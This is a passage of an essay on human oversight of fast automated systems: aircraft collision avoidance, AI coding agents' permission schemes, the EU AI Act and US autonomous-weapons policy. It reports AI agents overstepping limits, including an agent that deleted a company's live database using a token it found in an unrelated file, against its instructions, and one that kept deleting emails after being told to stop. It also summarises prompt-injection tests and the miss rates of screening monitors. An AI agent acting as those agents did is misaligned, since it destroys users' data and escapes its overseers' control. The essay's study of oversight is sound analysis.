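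Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. While that path clears the ground with some margin, the system does nothing. When the margin is almost gone, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and the warning had to come early enough for a person to respond. An F-16 diving at 500 knots and an angle of 30 degrees loses about 420 feet every second, and it needs a little over 700 feet to pull up at five times the force of gravity. A warning that gave the pilot five seconds to respond, as TCAS does, would have to sound 2,100 feet above that, when a pilot attacking a target might not yet intend to pull up. Pilots therefore heard warnings during dives they had under control,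 and they learned to ignore the system or switched it off.

The engineers who designed Auto GCAS ranked their aims to avoid repeating this. The system must first do no harm, meaning it should not cause accidents. Second, it must not impede the pilot. Preventing collisions comes third. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes so that it would not interrupt a pilot who is in control. But a system that pilots leave on may save more of them than one that intervenes more readily and that they turn off. The pilot can also cancel a recovery at any time with a switch on the control stick.

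In May 2016 a foreign pilot training in Arizona lost consciousness during a manoeuvre in an F-16. Auto GCAS took over and rolled the aircraft upright, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports. No warning could have helped, because the pilot was unconscious. The test squadron that proved the system had lost one of its pilots, Major Aaron George, and a photographer in 2001, when their jet flew into the ground. Its commander said that Auto GCAS could have saved them, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

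The Air Force began fitting the system to its newer F-16s in 2014. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the latest official count is 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. The total is probably higher by now. These figures are more convincing than a security company's count of computers it says it saved from ransomware, because an aircraft's path seconds before impact leaves little doubt that it would have crashed. They don't include recoveries that pilots found unnecessary.

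### Acting after the pilot's last chance

Auto GCAS can avoid impeding pilots because a computer can start a recovery later than a person can. In the 30-degree dive, a pilot who needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and react must begin doing so about 1,350 feet above the ground. A computer that reacts almost instantly can wait until about 800 feet. By then, a pilot who was going to recover by hand would already have started pulling up, and one who had not yet noticed the danger would be too late to prevent the crash, so the computer rarely overrules anyone.

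This principle depends on a gap between the last moment a person can act and the last moment the machine can. The longer the manoeuvre takes, the earlier both moments come. An airliner following the gentle TCAS profile needs about 13 seconds to move 300 feet, even if the autopilot reacts at once. TCAS also has to leave time for a human pilot on the other aircraft to respond, so it issues commands while the crew or the controller might still solve the problem another way. It therefore takes more discretion away from people than Auto GCAS does, and they have more reason to resist it.

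### Where the principle stops working

Auto GCAS protects only against hitting the ground, which does not move and is mapped. Rolling upright and pulling up is almost always the right response. The main exception is landing, when the pilot wants to reach the ground, so the system does not act when the landing gear is down. Similarly, TCAS gives no commands close to the ground, and on the Tupolev terrain alarms took priority over it.

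Other aircraft are harder to avoid than the ground because they can manoeuvre, and fighters often fly close together on purpose. The same developers have built an automatic system for avoiding collisions in the air and combined it with Auto GCAS. Weber describes the combination as the first fully automatic, integrated system of its kind for combat aircraft.

A Patriot crew has no safe action comparable to pulling up an aircraft. Firing can kill a friendly pilot and holding fire can let a missile through, even if the crew waits until the last second. Deciding whether to isolate a hospital's login system poses the same problem, although staff can reconnect it afterwards.

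Even a simple manoeuvre is dangerous if the computer is wrong about the situation. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to losing lift. In October 2018 and March 2019 it acted on false readings from a single sensor, and pushed the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software did not wait until the pilots' last chance to act, and its designers had not guarded against one faulty sensor setting it off.

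## Software agents that act faster than their users can read

An AI agent can ask the people supervising it for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, whereas TCAS commands are so rare that pilots get too little practice at following them. Most of the evidence on how people cope with so many requests comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers.

### How an agent acts

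An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that can read a file, run a command or send a message. The model receives the user's request and writes a call to one of the tools. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next call. This loop continues until the model finishes, asks the user a question or is interrupted. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works without stopping. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

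Separate software carries out each call, so a designer can put a check between the call and its execution. The check works whatever the model writes, whereas an instruction to the model only makes a behaviour more likely. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

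### Four ways to grant permission

The most cautious design keeps the user in the loop by asking before every action that could change something. A programmer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said this defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Users can reduce approval requests by listing commands that may run without them. These lists tend to become very broad. By June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule of this kind, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of the rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which in practice allows almost anything.

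Another design has a second model decide whether to allow an action, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without a check, because programmers can recover earlier versions. Most other actions go to a screening model, which sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, since a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve a bad action. The model first makes a quick, deliberately overcautious judgement, and reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, called Auto-review, in which a separate reviewer agent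 makes the final decision on actions at the edge of what the main agent may do.

A sandbox confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, where it can run freely because any damage stays inside. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, since someone must configure each new capability, and a task that needs the internet breaks the isolation.

A user who relies on a screening model or a sandbox is on the loop for the task as a whole, because they can stop the agent at any time, but out of the loop for a single command that finishes within a second.

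### What people do with permission requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not in itself show carelessness. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits, which suggests that they exercise judgement about how to do the work.

Independent researchers found similar habits in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review doesn't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents were more likely to approve actions without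 close review. Perhaps the heaviest users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but a survey can't show whether that is the reason.

| Behaviour | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests that Claude Code users approve | 97% | Anthropic |
| Plans that Claude Code users reject | 39% | Anthropic |
| Sessions in which newer users approve everything automatically | about 20% | Anthropic |
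| The same, for users with 750 sessions | over 40% | Anthropic |
| Practitioners who say they read requests carefully | 48% | Salerno and colleagues |
| Practitioners who say they approve by default | 21% | Salerno and colleagues |
| Practitioners who say they have become less careful over time | 34% | Salerno and colleagues |
| Careful code reviewers who often approve some actions without close review | 61% | Wu and colleagues |

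The survey respondents probably overestimated their own diligence, as people tend to do. Anthropic instead tested behaviour by paying 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The screening model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

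The testers refused only six commands that the screening model had let through, so having a tester also review every command the model allowed would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Testers also became less careful, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so programmers guarding their company's database would probably do better. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when it runs for longer. A clearly dangerous command is an easy test for a screening model. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the model missed 17 per cent of them. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless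 actions, or about two in a session of 500 actions. Anthropic wrote then that the automatic mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in automatic mode. But users chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

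OpenAI's screening has had at least one outside test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. The attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time against an OpenAI model with full access and 5.8 per cent of the time with Auto-review switched on. None succeeded against Claude models in automatic mode, but this gives little evidence about Anthropic's screening, because only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the same models without it. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

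In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve each of a simulated assistant's actions blocked slightly more of the unwanted ones than a screening model did. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. Of the 113 participants, who had no software background, some were asked to approve each action, some left the decision to the model, and some set standing rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Those who approved each action faced only 18 requests, in plain language, while Anthropic's testers had to read technical commands and often many more of them.

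The participants who set standing rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, about 20 percentage points less than those who had to approve each action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It came across a mismatched credential during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's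 data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway one command. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the live database and its backups.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old, so on Saturday customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, and that Crane announced this on 27 April.

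The agent's instructions were not to run destructive commands without being asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. The list is good evidence of what the instructions were but weak evidence of why the agent ignored them, because the agent wrote it afterwards.

Mandatory approval would have held the command until someone answered, so the nine seconds would not have mattered. But the request would have shown a web address, a token and a long identifier, with the word "volumeDelete" in the middle and no sign that the volume held live data. Someone who read it closely would probably have refused, because nobody had asked for a deletion, but judging by Anthropic's testers, many people would not have read it closely.

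A stop button would almost certainly have failed. Someone would have had to be watching, and to understand the command and press the button within nine seconds. Even then, stopping the agent would not have cancelled a request it had already sent.

A narrower credential would have protected the data without anyone watching. Crane had created the token only to manage web addresses and had not known that it could delete data. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that narrower tokens existed but the company had not made it obvious which one to choose. The narrower tokens Railway describes are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, not to a type of action, so one for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live system's data. Crane wants tokens limited by type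 of action as well, which would have prevented this.

The simplest remedy was to delay deletions. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its website, so that customers could undo them. Deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume that way on 13 April, according to *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. With the same delay, Crane would have had nearly two days left to undo the deletion after noticing it. Railway has since extended the delay to its programming interface.

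A separate backup saved the data in the end. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, though the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Recovery took about three days, so the backup limited the damage but did not prevent the outage.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom. More than half of the answers were limits on what agents can do, a clearer view of what they are doing, or a way to undo their actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that agents work with drafts, trial runs and recycle bins whenever a task allows. However, some actions, such as publishing a secret, cannot be undone.

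### Does supervision wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent must do their own work while checking the agent's steps, anticipating side effects and remembering the overall plan. The agent produces more than they can read, so they start approving by habit. It also does the work that would have kept their skills fresh. Bainbridge described this irony long ago, but Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human approval, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour that kind of output, which makes the next user less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

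Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both software and working conditions. Users could write down their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, or review a finished batch of related actions instead of a stream of single requests. Employers could plant known errors, called canaries, and give a supervisor who misses one a break or retraining. They could also have staff regularly do the work without AI, and choose supervisors who do not benefit when the agent's work is approved. The researchers warn that measuring how closely people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike tools that make them think harder.

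Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that better-trained models will make supervision unnecessary, because training on human preferences depends on the same tired people.

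The evidence is much stronger for lapses within a session than for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a canary test, and most testers failed it, with failures becoming more common as the session went on. Some of that decline may have been reasonable, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has reason to expect another. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other uses of AI and automation, and on users' own reports. Their paper does not test the aids. Breaks and batches seem worth trying first, because they are easy to introduce and directly address the decline over a session.

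### Interrupting instead of approving

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that people need not approve every action if they are "in a position to intervene when it matters". It found that users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of its turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent, even though experienced users also approved more actions automatically. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 per cent of practitioners said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 52 per cent said they checked the result at the end.

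Some of the increase would be expected even if supervision had not improved. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Users who reach hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Anthropic classified using a model, users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. These interruptions mostly steer the work, which suits writing code, where a wrong turn wastes a few minutes and the programmer can restore the earlier version. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of developers, found that this steering begins before the agent runs, when developers configure it and plan the task.

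None of this helps with a command that does its damage in nine seconds. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. If software could reliably identify those actions, a user would be asked to approve about eight in every 1,000 and might read each request. They could supervise the rest by interrupting. But irreversible actions are hard to identify. At PocketOS, the same deletion was reversible through one route and permanent through another.

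### What better displays can do

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft tested whether a better display helps people find an agent's mistakes (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows users its plan, actions and screenshots. Twelve people first tried the existing display. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, ten of the twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. Participants found the record of the agent's actions long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result.

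The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the record with another twelve people. A flowchart of the agent's process did worst, because participants who saw a reasonable process tended to accept a wrong answer. A list of the task's requirements did best. The final version set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a third group of twelve, people using it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

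With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Its participants judged finished answers and did not have to stop an action in progress. Finding errors faster would still help a supervisor who has only a short time to veto an action, but false confidence would make them less likely to veto it.

Displays also affect whether people can keep supervising for months. The eight tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students, and found the work repetitive. For the last few weeks, the researchers added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review and a way for them to share cases, and the tutors valued both. The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it changed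 what students saw, so the team used it to update the assistant only once.

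## What US weapons policy and the EU AI Act require of human supervisors

Two of the most quoted government rules on human supervision are US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on civilian AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The directive does not require a person in the loop, and the EU law requires one only for one narrow use. Neither sets a minimum time that a supervisor must have to intervene.

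### From engineering to weapons policy

The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*, published in 2009, was an early policy document that used the engineers' phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop". The plan predicted that computers would eventually observe, decide and act within millionths of a second. People would then increasingly be on the loop instead of in the loop, monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. Under the plan, political and military leaders would have to settle the legal and ethical questions before letting a machine make lethal decisions.

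Three years later, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used the same phrases to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It distinguishes weapons that fire only on a human command, weapons a person can override, and weapons that need no human input. It also counts a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. In its press release, Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that help restrain the killing of civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm they caused.

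The first version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is dated 21 November 2012, two days after that release, so it is very unlikely to have been a response. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, said it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and choose the moment to fire. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a whole model of tank does not.

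An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons with "in the loop", supervised autonomous weapons with "on the loop" and other autonomous weapons with "out of the loop". The match is loose because homing missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make the missile likely to find only the chosen target, even though there may be no way to call it back in flight. The operator is then in the loop only for choosing the target.

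The central requirement of the directive is that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the word is flexible and its meaning can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgement means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who turns on an autonomous weapon in a chosen area for a chosen hour may therefore have exercised enough judgement without seeing any of its targets.

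The directive neither requires a person in the loop nor bans autonomous weapons. Horowitz told reporters that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. It can be misread because weapons that engage only targets chosen by an operator have an easier route to approval.

US policy also requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input. The controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. This requirement addresses the mode confusion that contributed to the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18.

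### Reviews, and the exemption for fast defences

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a legal review has taken place. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this procedure in cases of urgent military need.

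Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones and target equipment rather than people. For bases and crewed vehicles, the exemption covers defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A Patriot battery defending an air base would probably qualify. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing, legal review and procurement.

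The exemption thus relies on an operator's supervision in the situations where a single shot is hardest to supervise. It is defensible as a judgement about risk, because a ship under missile attack has few good alternatives and a defensive weapon usually has a narrow range of targets, but it is harder to defend as a guarantee of human control. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it places no limits on software that attacks or isolates computers at machine speed.

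Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. In its assessment of the new version, Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. An official briefing campaigners in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons. Congress has since required the secretary of defense to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver.

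### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, so some of the 2023 provisions may no longer apply. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The definition sets no time limit, so being able to correct a system after it has made a mistake would satisfy it.

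The memorandum also requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms prohibiting the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

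Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked whether 90 days was enough time for analysis. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that an adversary might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define human judgement more closely. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June, would require weapons to let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an engagement, to include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and to keep records of how the system chose its targets. It would also prohibit using autonomy or AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's language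 would become law.

Others think the definitions cover the wrong object. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, observes that officials apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or missile, although software earlier in the process increasingly selects the targets. CSIS wants the directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a complete rewrite.

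Under the 2023 definitions, a weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects each target it strikes, even if a program suggests a hundred targets an hour. The operator may do little more than accept the program's list. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

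### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. The convention's November 2026 review conference in Geneva was to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

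By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. One proposal called for negotiators to finish a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries weakened the text over the following days. At 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30 a.m., both had been removed after Russia objected.

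The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding. Løvold, who supports a treaty, thinks the outcome gives Russia and the United States a veto over future rules. Ziegler (2026), a Swiss professor of international law, also describes the agreement as minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The United States does not support a ban, and argues that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties by making strikes more accurate. For now, the general laws of war and national policies such as the directive determine what a weapon's supervisor must be able to do.

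### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use. The maker can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out.

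The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

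A separate article of the EU AI Act requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Makers therefore have to do more than tell customers to watch the product, and customers can't give the job to someone with no power to stop it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human approval before action only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

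These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Few of the fast machines in the earlier cases would come under Article 14 even then. The Act excludes military systems and leaves aircraft and cars largely to their own safety laws. Its list of high-risk uses omits share trading, and its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The list does include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, but a conventional protection relay on a power grid would not count, because it only follows rules that engineers wrote and is not AI in the Act's sense.

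### The same phrases with different meanings

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not use the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". The first two appear in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), by an expert group that advised the European Commission before it drafted the Act. The guidelines use "in command" as the third term in place of "out of the loop".

| Source | In the loop | On the loop | Third term |
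|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | The weapon fires only on a human command | A person can override the weapon | Out of the loop: no human input |
| Congressional Research Service, 2026 | The weapon engages only targets that an operator selected | Operators can monitor and halt engagements | Out of the loop: the weapon selects and engages by itself |
| EU expert group, 2019 | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | A person can intervene during design and monitor the system in use | In command: a person oversees the system's overall activity and decides when and how to use it |

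The expert group thought that intervening in every decision cycle was often neither possible nor desirable. Its definition of "on the loop" is much weaker than the American one. An engineer who helped design a grid controller and now watches its output, with no means of stopping it, is on the loop by the group's definition but out of the loop by those used in the earlier cases.

Being "in command" is a different kind of authority, the power to decide not to use a system at all or to set how much discretion its users keep. A general who forbids automatic fire near an airport is in command even when not watching the weapons. The expert group also advised that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, which is good advice for machines that nobody can stop in time.

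Usage also varies within American policy. The Congressional Research Service contrasts supervised weapons with lethal autonomous ones, whereas the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous. The directive's 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it appeared, referred to intervention by "a human operator", while the 2023 version refers only to "an operator". The change makes no legal difference, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

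Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen think the drift in these terms suits those who want less human involvement. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), they argue that engineers originally used "in the loop" for a person who could halt the system, and that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people further away. Most policy documents now use "on the loop" for someone who can halt a system, so even critics of the drift do not all use the terms the same way.

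### One second to object

Suppose a ship's gun displays each approaching object it selects and fires one second later unless the operator presses a stop button. An alert operator could stop every shot by reflex, but would find it much harder to tell within that second whether each object is a missile or a friendly aircraft.

Under the directive this is an autonomous weapon. Whether it counts as operator-supervised depends on how much damage is acceptable before the operator can stop it. Suppose the gun displays a new object every three seconds and fires at each one a second later. If the operator needs six seconds from the first display to recognise a mistake and stop the gun, it will already have fired twice. The supervision has worked if the objects were harmless debris, since the ship has only wasted some ammunition, but it has failed if the first object was an airliner. The same gun could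 therefore meet the definition in an empty ocean but not near an airport.

If the gun qualifies and only defends the ship against missile attacks, it needs no senior review. If the Navy wanted to use it to attack, senior officials would have to review it, but they could approve it without lengthening the window.

The designers could also make the gun fire only if the operator approves within one second. If each approval counted as selecting the target, the gun would become semi-autonomous and would not need a senior review for any use. The operator would have no more time to think than before and might start approving by habit, as users of coding agents do. One benefit is that the gun would not fire if the operator did nothing.

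Suppose an AI controller on a power grid disconnects a factory one second after displaying its decision. The controller would probably comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act if its maker provided a clear display, a stop button that hands control to a simpler backup system, and a way to reconnect the factory, because the article accepts reversing an output as well as overriding it, and the stop button would prevent further disconnections. If the disconnection could cause an explosion, a regulator could reasonably object that nobody can oversee the controller effectively. No court has yet had to decide how much time effective oversight needs.

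Complying with US weapons policy or the EU AI Act would not give the supervisor a usable veto over the system's first action. It would make later actions easier to stop, and designers would have to test the system and explain it to its supervisors.

### Who the clauses bind

Leins and Kaspersen consider "on the loop" dangerous because it implies control that people cannot exercise. Complex systems often leave supervisors no time to challenge them, and network delays reduce that time when the supervisor is far away. People also get bored, and no one person understands all the sensors, data and code. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of a nuclear attack was false. Leins and Kaspersen say he had 30 minutes, while machines now decide in milliseconds.

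The contrast is less direct than it looks, because what matters is how long a person has to veto an action, and designers can make even a machine that decides in a millisecond wait before it acts. But where waiting would defeat the machine's purpose, as in missile defence, the criticism holds. An organisation can then comply by posting someone at a screen who will take the blame for a decision they did not really make. Hawley made the same complaint about the rules for Patriot crews.

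Defenders of these clauses can answer that an operator's veto is only a small part of them. Most of the directive's duties fall on people who act long before a weapon fires. Developers must test it, commanders must use it only as tested and approved, and the services must certify that operators are trained to use it. Article 14 also places obligations on the maker first. Leins and Kaspersen would accept some of this, because they want experts involved throughout a system's life and organisations to ask first whether automation suits the task. Some philosophers also locate meaningful human control partly in design and command.

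The reply is strongest when a duty produces something others can check, such as a limit on where and for how long a weapon may operate. A machine can enforce that limit at any speed, and an investigator can later find out who set it and whether it was sensible. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is much harder to check, especially when the reviews are secret. Reports to Congress may help, but only if they describe the limits officials approved and how well the weapons kept within them.

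## Control through rules written in advance

When no one can intervene in time, people control a machine mainly through rules they set before it runs. Circuit breakers, the market access rule and the N-1 rule for power grids all work this way. This is arguably human control, because a person decides once for a whole class of cases and the machine applies that decision to each one. The US Navy's Aegis system is a good test of this argument because the people who write its rules also go to sea with it.

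### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Aegis, in service since 1983, connects a warship's radar to its missiles and other weapons. The crew programs its central computer with rules called doctrine statements. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a serving officer at the Naval War College, describes them as if-then rules. The computer tests each object the radar detects against conditions such as its range, height, course, speed and reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal.

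Each statement also sets how much the computer may do when an object meets the conditions. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution and a person decides whether to fire. In Auto SM, it works out more of it, but someone must still act before a missile launches, so the crew remains in the loop. In Auto-Special, it fires unless someone stops it, which puts the crew on the loop. A captain can apply Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles at the same time.

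A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors starts writing the doctrine statements months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives in a new region, the crew checks whether anything there would trigger the statements in peacetime. This check is safe because a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, cuts the power that launches missiles. Only the captain may activate the statements, unless the captain has delegated that authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's weapons during a watch.

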